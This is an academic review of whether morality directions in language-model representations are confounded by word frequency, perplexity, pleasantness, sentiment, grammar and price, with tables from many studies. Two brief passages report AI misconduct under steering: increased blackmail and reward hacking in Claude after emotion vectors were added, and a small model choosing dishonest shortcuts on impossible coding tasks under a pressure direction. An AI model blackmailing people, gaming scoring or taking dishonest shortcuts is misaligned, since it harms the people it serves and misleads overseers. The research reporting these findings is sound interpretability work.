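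van Loon and colleagues conclude that the scores were really measuring how rare the African-American names were, because the vectors tend to group rare words with negative ones. Most of the figures fit this explanation, but the association with residential segregation only fell from −0.19 to −0.12. Adjusting for poverty, education, population and region had the same effect on it. Frequency may also help to explain why whitening removed so many associations with names in the experiments by Ono and colleagues.

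### Frequency in contextual models

Frequency also affects the context-dependent vectors of models such as BERT. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of sentences that use the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. They counted two uses as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of their BERT vectors was above 0.8. Among the most common words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but this rule picked out only 25%. Cosine similarity also fell as word frequency rose when they looked only at pairs with the same meaning, and when they adjusted for the number of senses a word has.

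One reason seems to be that a common word's vectors are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with the word's log frequency. A value score for a common word may therefore vary more from sentence to sentence, so it would be sensible to average it over several contexts.

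In shuffled Wikipedia, different common words were unusually similar to each other, whereas in BERT, even two uses of the same common word are unusually dissimilar. A correction designed for static vectors may therefore not suit a contextual model. For BERT, a simple linear correction that added frequency to cosine similarity raised the explained share of variance in human similarity ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) proposes adjusting the lengths of the vectors instead.

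Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, tested a pleasantness score directly against frequency. They put American first names into the sentence "This person's name is …" and compared each name's vector with those of pleasant and unpleasant words. These are the correlations between frequency and pleasantness for the names of racial minorities:

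| Model | 25 words of each kind | 8 words of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.492 | −0.021 |
| GPT-2 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| T5 | 0.020 | 0.229 |
| XLNet | −0.139 | 0.020 |

With the longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, rarer names had clearly less pleasant scores in BERT, but with the shorter lists the effect disappeared. The names and the model were the same, so the effect came from the choice of words in the lists. One possible cause is a difference in frequency between the pleasant and unpleasant words. The lower scores also may not be due to rarity itself, because the rarer names may have appeared in more negative contexts in the training text.

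Another effect was consistent across all four models. When Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 contexts, the vectors of rare names changed less from one context to another than those of common names. Rare names were also more likely to consist of several tokens. If rare moral words behave in the same way, the surrounding sentence will affect the score of "magnanimous" less than that of "kind". (An erratum by Wolfe (2022) withdrew a separate finding about how the names' vectors change between layers.)

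Frequency also affects the answers of more recent models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether language models can tell if one statement follows from another. The models tended to be right when word frequency pointed to the correct answer and made more mistakes when it was misleading or less helpful. Further training on inference tasks strengthened this tendency. The experiment didn't involve value, but it shows that a model can do well on a test partly by using frequency.

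### Perplexity

Word frequency isn't enough for comparing whole sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, but the second is less expected. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

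Perplexity could be mistaken for value if the wrong acts in a test are also the more surprising ones. If the right act in every pair is returning a lost wallet and the wrong act is throwing it into a river, a direction that tracked surprise would get every pair right. Perplexity depends on the model, so researchers should calculate it with the model that supplied the hidden states. The formula assumes that the model reads from left to right. BERT uses the context on both sides, so researchers have to mask each token in turn and use the probability that BERT gives it.

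### Matching and regression

Matching the good and bad words by frequency removes the difference in frequency before the researcher extracts a direction. The researcher counts how often each candidate word occurs in text similar to the model's training data and takes the logarithm of each count. They then pair each good word with a bad word of similar frequency and check that the two lists have similar average log frequencies. Valentini and colleagues recommend this for bias scores, but note that it can be difficult with long lists. They also suggest repeating documents before training to equalise the frequencies, which only people who train their own embeddings can do.

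Matching good and bad words by frequency keeps frequency out of the difference in means, as an example with invented counts shows. Let the first coordinate of each vector be 1 for a virtue and −1 for a vice, and let the second be the base-10 logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose each good word on an unmatched list occurs 100,000 times and each bad word 1,000 times, so that their average vectors are (1, 5) and (−1, 3). The difference in means is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to unit length. On a matched list, the second coordinates cancel and the direction is (1, 0).

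| Word | Occurrences | Vector | Score, unmatched list | Score, matched list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 100,000 | (1, 5) | 4.2 | 1 |
| Murder | 1,000,000 | (−1, 6) | 3.5 | −1 |
| Magnanimous | 1,000 | (1, 3) | 2.8 | 1 |
| Embezzle | 1,000 | (−1, 3) | 1.4 | −1 |

The unmatched direction correctly ranks "kind" above "embezzle", but it also ranks "murder" above "magnanimous". A test list of common virtues and rare vices would not reveal this error, so rare virtues and common vices are the most useful test items. Unpleasant duties are useful in the same way for separating morality from pleasantness.

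For sentences, one can write pairs of versions that differ in a single act and keep only the pairs whose two versions have similar perplexity. Small differences will remain, so the morally right act should be the more surprising one in about half of the pairs.

When matching isn't possible, regression can adjust the scores afterwards:

score = a + b × moral rating + c × log frequency + error

Here, b is the effect of the moral rating among words of equal frequency. With the unmatched scores for the four words above, the regression gives the correct value of 0.71 for both b and c. With only "kind" and "embezzle", it can't separate the two effects, because "kind" is both the virtue and the more common word. Perplexity can replace log frequency in the formula when the items are sentences.

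If moral ratings and log frequency have correlation r, the variance of the estimate of b is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.03 for r = 0.18 and about 10 for r = 0.95. Regression should therefore work well on a broad sample of vocabulary and badly on a list where nearly all the virtues are common words. Regression also assumes that the effect of log frequency is linear, so comparing words within narrow frequency bands is a useful check.

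Both methods can remove too much. If people rarely describe an act because they disapprove of it, the rarity of those descriptions carries some information about the act's moral value, and adjusting for frequency will remove some of it. Continuing to work after the adjustment is therefore a demanding test for a direction, and one that gets weaker may still have contained some moral information.

### What this means for published value directions

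The evidence on MoralDirection is indirect. The random sets that Schramowski and colleagues drew from the 1,000 most common verbs contain no very rare words. But under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common of these verbs could still be about 1,000 times as frequent as the least common. The wide gap between the scores for "killing people" and "killing time" is better evidence against a pure frequency axis, because "people" and "time" are both very common.

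Cho and colleagues ran their perplexity check on a model's moral ratings, but a direction in the model's hidden states could depend on perplexity more than those ratings do.

High accuracy can't rule out an effect of word frequency or perplexity on the morality direction of Zou and colleagues, because either would raise the accuracy if it differed between the right and wrong scenarios. Their method offers some protection, because if every prompt ends with the same token, that token's frequency can't affect the ranking. However, the token's hidden state may still carry information about how common or surprising the earlier words were. Correlating the scores with each scenario's perplexity would test this.

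## Pleasant and unpleasant: affective valence as the rival explanation

Morally good and bad words can have the same frequency and still differ in pleasantness. *Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts*, a study of bilingual readers, used 46 English words with a moral meaning, such as "kindness" and "donate", and 46 with an immoral meaning, such as "murder". It matched the two lists for frequency, length, familiarity and arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), but the moral words still had significantly higher pleasantness ratings.

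This matters because pleasantness is close to the main dimension of word meaning for people, and it is easy to find in language models too.

### Evaluation in human language

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Ratings on many of these scales are correlated, so factor analysis, a relative of PCA, can reduce them to a few dimensions. As Hollowell (2026) recounts in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the top dimensions were evaluation and activity, which correspond roughly to pleasantness and arousal.

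The correspondence is only rough because Osgood's evaluation dimension combines several kinds of approval. Its scales include pleasant–unpleasant, but also kind–cruel and honest–dishonest. If a model's vectors have the same leading dimension, a researcher could reasonably call it "good versus bad" without knowing how much of it is moral.

Later ratings, known as valence norms, measure only how words make people feel. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) lists several for English, ranging from about 1,000 to about 20,000 words. The widely used norms by Warriner and colleagues cover nearly 14,000 words. Raters were asked how happy or unhappy they felt while reading each word, according to the instructions reproduced in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024).

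Even these ratings contain moral reactions. According to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), "pedophile" and "rapist" scored 1.3 out of 9, while "happiness" and "vacation" scored 8.5. Readers presumably feel bad about the words at the bottom partly because they name people who commit terrible wrongs, though the words at the top name pleasures rather than virtues.

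Agreement with valence norms is therefore weak evidence that a score measures moral valence. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) estimated the moral polarity of words from their vectors and found that the estimates correlated significantly with the valence norms by Warriner and colleagues. The paper plausibly assumes that morally repulsive ideas evoke unpleasant feelings, but a method that measured only pleasantness would pass this check even more easily.

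### How closely moral and affective ratings agree

The correlation of 0.96 that Shirai and Watanabe found between pleasantness and morality comes mostly from episodes in which somebody does right or wrong. Their averages for different kinds of episode, on scales from 1 to 9, show where the two ratings separate:

| Kind of episode | Pleasantness | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for somebody | 7.41 | 7.63 |
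| Harming somebody | 1.89 | 2.05 |
| Betraying one's group | 2.94 | 3.26 |
| Pleasant event, no moral content | 6.88 | 5.83 |
| Everyday event, no moral content | 5.84 | 5.71 |
| Unpleasant event, no moral content | 3.43 | 4.99 |

Betrayals score only half a point lower on pleasantness than misfortunes that are nobody's fault, but 1.7 points lower on morality. For each point of pleasantness, the morality score rises by about one point between harm and care, but by only a quarter of a point between unpleasant and pleasant events without moral content. A score that measured only pleasantness would rise at the same rate in both cases.

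The high overall correlation may also be partly due to the procedure. Participants rated each episode for pleasantness and morality together, so one answer could influence the other. For *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, participants rated a whole batch of images on one scale before starting the next.

Averaging over people can also raise correlations. In the same database, average ratings of how strongly images evoke care and how strongly they evoke fairness correlate at 0.58. Within individual participants, the correlation averaged 0.32 and was negative for 11% of them. Pleasantness and morality may likewise correlate less strongly in one person's judgements than in a group's averages.

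People can also sort unpleasant acts into wrong ones and merely disgusting ones. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* used short Chinese phrases of both kinds in an experiment on brain responses. "Eating a person" counted as wrong, "eating rotten meat" as disgusting but acceptable, and "eating spaghetti" as neutral. The study kept a phrase only if at least 80% of pilot participants put it in the same category. These phrases would make a good test for a value direction, because rotten meat should fall near cannibalism on a direction for pleasantness but near spaghetti on a moral one.

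### A sentiment direction in language models

Hollis and Westbury (2016), whose work Hollowell summarises, had already found pleasantness, but not arousal, among the leading principal components of static word vectors.

How prominent valence is in word vectors depends on what the vectors are trained to do. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, compared Czech word vectors from several models. In a translation model, the first component separated nouns from verbs or from adjectives, depending on the direction of translation. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the first component ran from words such as "stupidity" to words such as "magnificent". "Titanic" was at the positive end, evidently because reviewers admired the film, even though the word also refers to a shipwreck, so the component tracked sentiment rather than affective valence.

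Language models don't need training on reviews to represent sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks. To test whether models use this direction, they removed it while a model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on a two-way choice, where guessing gives 50%, would fall to about 60%.

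Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be storing a summary of the preceding words there. Tigges and colleagues also found such summaries at names and other punctuation.

Sentiment can affect any value direction taken from the last token of a text, because even a full stop can carry the sentiment of the whole sentence. Balancing the individual words for pleasantness may not remove that sentiment, since "he stopped the torture" and "he didn't stop the torture" use nearly the same words.

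In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a similar direction using only about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. The method averages the last-token hidden states within each category and applies PCA to the nine averages. Four of the categories are unpleasant and four are pleasant, so the first component should separate the two groups for the same reason that PCA separates good verbs from bad ones.

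In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a positive review sentence scored higher on this direction than a negative one 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for logistic regression trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Since guessing would give 50%, the direction achieves about 83% of logistic regression's improvement over guessing. Radwan compares the raw scores instead, and describes the direction as reaching 93% of the supervised performance.

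Radwan also removed the direction from three models at every layer and token:

| Model | Sentiment accuracy before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. There were only three random directions per model, but the contrast is large enough to show that these models use the direction to judge sentiment. Llama must also have other ways to judge sentiment, because its accuracy stayed well above chance without it.

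However, PCA on emotions doesn't always find pleasantness. When Radwan applied the same method to brain recordings of people watching videos, joy and fear fell on the same side of the first component. That component seemed to track arousal, and Radwan had to use labels to find pleasantness.

A pleasantness direction derived from stories about emotions may itself contain some moral information. Stories about anger and disgust often involve somebody who has behaved badly, and stories about tenderness and inspiration often involve kindness. Removing the pleasantness direction from a moral direction could therefore remove some of the moral information the researcher wants to keep.

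### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of this kind is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). Hollowell describes the method in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. Each story had to convey its emotion without naming it. Because every emotion appeared with the same topics, topic alone could not explain the differences between the emotions' averages.

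Sofroniew and colleagues averaged Claude's hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. As a further control, they removed from every emotion's vector the top principal components of emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of the variance.

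In a PCA of the 171 emotion vectors, the first component explained about 27% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human pleasantness ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The second explained about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. The number of emotions and the shared topics make this much better evidence than a handful of hand-picked texts. But the 27% is a share of the differences between emotions, so it doesn't mean that pleasantness accounts for a quarter of the variation in ordinary text.

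The researchers also added some of the emotion vectors to Claude's hidden states. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that this changed the model's preferences and increased blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Since an emotional direction can affect moral conduct, a change in conduct does not show that the direction causing it is moral.

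Three later studies indicate how general the pleasantness axis is. Hollowell repeated the analysis with new stories from Claude and the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with pleasantness. The axis therefore doesn't require assistant training, although an assistant still wrote the stories. The token embeddings alone, before the model had processed any context, correlated at 0.48, so part of the axis comes from word choice.

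van der Ben and colleagues studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. The correlation peaked at between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and on which model had written the stories. These are the best layers out of 30 or 40, and other layers did far worse. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network. In Gemma, with the stories by Apertus, it peaked at layer 16 and had almost disappeared by layer 18, though the overall arrangement of the emotions had hardly changed.

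The pleasantness direction also differed between layers. In Apertus with its own stories, the cosine similarity between any two layers' directions was at most 0.49 in absolute value, so a pleasantness direction from one layer is a poor control for a moral direction from another.

The highest figures come from the least demanding test. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 (range 0.47 to 0.98) between the first component and human pleasantness ratings in models that process both text and images. But each correlation uses only six emotions, and six random points would produce a correlation of 0.81 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

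### Good news and bad news

A direction computed from emotion stories could reflect the stories' vocabulary or subject matter. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tried to rule out subject matter by giving small Llama and Qwen models 100 sets of messages about academic, career and personal news. The messages in each set differ only in how something turned out. In one set, for example, one message announces acceptance to a PhD programme, another announces rejection, and a neutral one mentions an email about the programme.

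Venkatesh scored the model's next word by comparing the probabilities of warm words, such as "congratulations" and "wonderful", with those of flatter ones, such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Good news should raise the score above that of the neutral message, and bad news should lower it. When both happened for the same set, Venkatesh counted a flip.

| Model | Good news raised score | Bad news lowered score | Product of the two | Flips |
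|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

If the two changes were independent coin tosses, flips would occur 25% of the time, not the 50% that Venkatesh uses as the chance level. A model that responded only to the topic would move both scores the same way and never flip. The evidence against the topic explanation is therefore stronger than Venkatesh suggests. But the flip rates are almost exactly the products of the two separate success rates, so the flip test adds little to those rates.

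The test also does not rule out a response to single words such as "accepted" and "rejected". A few messages are harder to judge from single words. In one, biopsy results "came back positive", which is bad news even though "positive" usually has pleasant associations. A set of such messages would separate the pleasantness of an outcome from the usual associations of the words.

Venkatesh used activation patching to find where the models process the news, inserting hidden states from the good or bad message into the run on the neutral one. Bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53 to 66% of the way. This may be because words for bad outcomes are easier to recognise without context, a possibility Venkatesh also considers. However, most of the "negative" words in the score are neutral, so the score does not measure good and bad news in the same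 way. If the difference is real, a value direction from an early layer may mainly separate bad outcomes from everything else.

Venkatesh then computed a good-news direction by difference in means. Adding it to the hidden states made the models' next words warmer for 92 to 100% of 50 neutral prompts, and subtracting it made them less warm for 70 to 84%.

A pleasantness direction derived from these messages should contain less moral value than one derived from emotion stories, because a rejection or a bad biopsy result is unpleasant but usually nobody has done wrong. If a moral direction also separated the acceptances from the rejections, it would evidently be tracking pleasantness to some degree.

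### A first component from seven conditions

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) found a first component that explained 59.5% of the variance, more than twice the share in the Claude study. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. After its first attempt, the model received a follow-up in one of eight tones, with 20 conversations for each: calm, pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat.

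For each tone except calm, Usman averaged the last-token hidden states of the final answers, subtracted the calm average and scaled the result to length one. PCA on the seven resulting vectors gave the 59.5%. This figure is not comparable with Claude's 27%, because the smallest share of variance the first component can explain depends on the number of vectors. PCA subtracts the average of the seven vectors, which leaves at most six directions of variation, so the first component must explain at least about 17%. With 171 vectors, the minimum is about 0.6%.

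Usman interprets the component as a positive–negative axis because it has a cosine similarity of 0.951 with a direction from the encouraging and curious tones to the pressuring, threatening and shaming ones. Usman chose these labels after seeing the map and left out approval and urgency, the two tones furthest from calm. Both directions also come from the same seven vectors, so they lie in the same six-dimensional space, where even two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.4.

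The follow-ups also differ in their moral advice. The encouraging one says that "honesty here is the right move", while the pressuring one says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable, so the pleasant tones tend to favour honesty. The first component could reflect pleasantness, moral advice or the different answers that followed, and seven conditions are too few to separate these possibilities.

Usman presents the map as exploratory. A test of whether the pressure direction affects behaviour used only four prompts. Adding the direction made the 2-billion-parameter version of the model more likely to choose a dishonest shortcut (from 51.8% to 58.7%) but made the smaller model less likely (from 15.8% to 11.8%).

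### The wellbeing study

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, come closest to presenting a pleasantness axis as an ethical one. They describe their work as extending the moral dimension that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT, and they test it on the wellbeing section of ETHICS, called "Utilitarianism". ETHICS is a large dataset of moral scenarios that also covers justice, duties, virtues and common-sense morality.

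This part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States, and other workers checked the rankings. In one pair, the correct answer is that eating an apple that looks sweet but turns out to be sour is more pleasant than eating a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent.

Freire and colleagues converted each scenario into an embedding, standardised the coordinates and ran PCA on the training scenarios. For a pair S and T, the score on the first component u is

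u · S − u · T

Logistic regression on the labels then determines which sign means "more pleasant" and sets a threshold. It can't change the direction when there is only one component.

With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component alone ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. BERT-large, after fine-tuning on the whole training set, reached 74.6%. The test set has about 5,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The best result with 300 components was 81.8%, so a good deal of relevant information lies outside the first component.

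The 73.9% is one of the better results from 14 models, each tested with five prompts. Accuracy with a single component varied considerably between prompts, and in Microsoft's DeBERTa models it sometimes fell as model size increased. With 300 components, accuracy never fell with size in any of the four model families. Larger models therefore seem to contain more information about pleasantness, but pleasantness is not always the largest source of variation in their embeddings.

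Freire and colleagues also ran PCA on the differences between the paired embeddings. Since u · S − u · T equals u · (S − T), the two methods differ only in the data that determine u. On average, using the differences helped slightly or had no effect.

These results are good evidence that pleasantness is prominent in these embeddings, but not evidence for a moral direction, because the labels record which scenario is more pleasant. For example, eating a sour apple and eating detergent are both unwise at most, so moral value could not help rank them. Three of the five prompts also mention pleasantness, though the best result used the scenario alone.

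The name "Utilitarianism" makes this easy to miss, because utilitarians judge an act by its effects on the wellbeing of everyone it affects, whereas these labels usually concern one person's experience. A thief's holiday on a stolen credit card could rank as very pleasant in this dataset, but a utilitarian would also count the victim's loss. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset gives a narrow view of ethics and suggest testing its other parts. Those parts would require moral judgements, but pleasantness could still be a confound.

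### When overlap may be faithful

The overlap between pleasantness and moral value, treated so far as a confound, also exists in people, and a model that learns from human writing should presumably represent it. A moral direction with no trace of affect might therefore represent human morality less accurately.

Moral psychology gives this argument some support. *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* describes a proposal that moral judgement has two components, a quick affective reaction and a slower normative evaluation. They can operate independently, but they can also be active together and influence each other. On this account, some of the affect in a moral verdict is part of how people reach it.

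Philosophers disagree about whether feeling is part of moral judgement. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that people recognise virtue through a feeling of pleasure. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a man whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy and who still helps others out of duty, without any inclination to do so. Kant holds that this act has moral worth.

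Even Hume distinguished the virtuous from the pleasant. He pointed out that wine and music also give pleasure, and that people can respect an enemy's good qualities even though those qualities harm them. Hume, Kant and the utilitarians can therefore all accept that a right act may be unpleasant, so researchers can test a direction on unpleasant duties without deciding whose account of moral judgement is correct.

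People's moral ratings can be used to judge how much a value direction should overlap with pleasantness, because they already include any influence that feeling has on moral judgement. The direction should therefore match people's moral ratings of unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs, and any further shift towards pleasantness is an error. The averages from Shirai and Watanabe suggest that a misfortune without moral content should score about neutral, and a pleasant event slightly above neutral. A direction that scored the PhD rejection like a betrayal would overlap with pleasantness much more than people's moral ratings do.

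Emotion may well affect moral judgment more in models than in people. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion shifted models' verdicts more consistently than people's. Researchers could make the same comparison for directions in a model's representations by using moral stimuli controlled for valence, or by calculating partial correlations with human ratings.

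A similarity between the two directions is not an error in itself. Suppose a model represents each act as

x = m × a + p × b

where m is the act's moral value, p is its pleasantness, and a and b are directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The projection of x onto a is m + 0.5p. A cancer diagnosis with m = 2 and p = −2 then scores 1, half of what it should. But the projection onto a − 0.5b is 0.75m, which does not depend on pleasantness at all. The model has kept the two properties separate although their directions overlap, and the error comes from the researcher's choice of direction.

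Finally, a direction can match people's moral judgements without being a good guide to conduct. People judge events as slightly more moral when they are pleasant. A researcher who wants to describe human judgement should keep this effect, but a developer who wants to screen a model's output probably should not.

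## An experiment that varies moral value separately from grammar, price and valence

A moral direction might mistakenly pick up kinds of good other than pleasantness, such as the grammaticality of a sentence or the high price of a watch. Cho and colleagues used grammar and price as controls in a study of about 30 language models. If a model represented only general approval, its moral ratings should rise when a sentence is grammatical or mentions something expensive, and its grammar and price ratings should rise when someone in the sentence does a good deed. The researchers call this overlap value entanglement.

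An earlier version of the study by Cho and colleagues compared only moral and grammatical good. Leshinskaya had already worked on pleasantness with Chakroff in *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023), which set out to separate moral value from hedonic value, or pleasure, in GPT-3.5 embeddings.

### Seventeen acts in 136 sentences

The test sentences describe 17 acts in the first person, of which seven are good, seven are bad and three are neutral. The acts range from donating a kidney to a stranger to planning an attack on a crowd, and the neutral ones include taking the elevator. In one set of 68 sentences, each act appears in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In the other set, each act appears with four background objects of increasing price. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a $39,500 Patek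 Philippe.

Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences with errors from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. Each sentence has ratings from about 41 people. Because nobody rated both properties, one answer could not influence the other, as it could in the Japanese study of pleasantness and morality. The average ratings for two of the acts show how well people kept the properties apart:

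| Sentence | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life." | 9.05 | 8.88 |
| "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." | 8.66 | −7.00 |
| "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients." | −8.14 | 8.21 |
| "I sells fake cancers medications for desperately patients since many weeks quietly." | −9.20 | −7.45 |

Over all 68 sentences, the two ratings correlated at only 0.05, but a few errors changed the moral content. The moral rating for testifying against corruption fell from 5.35 to 2.09 in the most garbled version, perhaps because it can mean that the speaker threatened the family.

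Cho and colleagues also checked whether the models could still recover the meaning of the garbled sentences. They had 11 models repair each sentence and used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the repairs with the originals. At least 91% of the repairs kept the same people and actions. Many repairs of the most garbled sentences added details such as "last night", but this happened about equally often for good, neutral and bad acts.

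The price set has no human ratings, so retail price is the standard of comparison. A model whose price ratings depend on morality is therefore wrong about prices, but it may be no less accurate than people, who might also undervalue a clock that hangs beside a seller of fake cancer drugs.

Both sets contain only 17 acts, which limits what we can conclude from them about morality. Each act appears in four versions, so an accidental feature of one act affects four sentences at once, and the four don't count as independent evidence. Testing more models doesn't help, because they all rate the same acts.

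### Ratings of morality, grammar and price

Each model rated random batches of ten sentences, 100 times, on the same scale from −10 to 10. For price, −10 meant close to $0 and 10 meant more than $1,000,000. The table shows the correlations for some of the models. The last column compares a model's price ratings with its own moral ratings, and the others compare its ratings with people's or with the logarithm of the retail price.

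| Model | Moral ratings and people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and real price | Price ratings and moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
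| Mistral Small 24B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The moral ratings agree closely with people's in every model and hardly change with grammatical errors or prices. The grammar and price ratings are much less independent of morality. Among the 31 models in the main comparison, moral ratings correlated significantly with grammar ratings in 11 and with price ratings in 19. In Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo, the price ratings follow the morality of the act much more closely than the price of the object.

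One pair of sentences shows the size of the effect. Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although it contains no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending a "retirement saving" on clean water, which contains a small error. People gave the first sentence 8.22 and the second 4.95.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show almost no entanglement. Cho and colleagues observe that the effect on grammar is largely confined to open models, but there are exceptions. GPT-3.5, an older closed model, has a correlation of 0.56 between its grammar ratings and people's moral ratings, while the open model Kimi K2.5 has only 0.08. The number of parameters did not predict entanglement (correlations of 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price), which counts against the idea that small models entangle kinds of value because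 they have too few dimensions to represent them separately. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, so something about their training may matter more than size.

### What happens when the prompt changes

The researchers then repeated the ratings with three other prompts, using only the models that had shown significant entanglement. One prompt defined each property, another gave examples with ratings, and the third told the model to reason step by step before giving a score. These are the numbers of models in which the correlation was still significant:

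| Prompt | Grammar (11 models) | Price (19 models) |
|---|---|---|
| With definitions | 6 | 5 |
| With examples | 10 | 16 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

Most of the models can evidently judge grammar and price separately from morality, but they often fail to when they answer without reasoning first. Reasoning did not help all of them. The correlation between price and moral ratings fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 for Qwen2.5 7B, and it rose from 0.56 to 0.69 for Gemma 2 27B.

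The results with definitions suggest that some models had misinterpreted the question about price. Adding a definition of price as "independent of any moral or emotional connotations" lowered OLMo's correlation from 0.89 to 0.01. OLMo's original result may therefore reflect the word "value" in the prompt more than how the model represents prices.

Examples made the grammar ratings worse in 10 of the 11 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between grammar and moral ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The content of the examples may have caused this, since the most grammatical one is about children playing happily in a garden, and one of the ungrammatical ones is about a boy who doesn't go to school.

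### The directions and their validation

Ratings don't show how a model's hidden states represent value, so Cho and colleagues computed directions for morality, grammar and price in nine open models. They used difference in means on the hidden state of the last token at each layer.

The moral direction comes from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. Many of the good acts are heroic and frightening, such as hiding a hunted child from soldiers or carrying water into a war zone. This direction may therefore contain less pleasantness than one built from verbs such as "smile" and "cuddle". It probably still contains some, because bad acts such as setting off a nuclear device or engineering a virus against an ethnic group are unpleasant.

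The grammar direction comes from morally neutral pairs such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". The price direction comes from objects such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. Neither list contains good or bad deeds, so moral differences in the lists cannot explain any effect of morality on scores along these directions.

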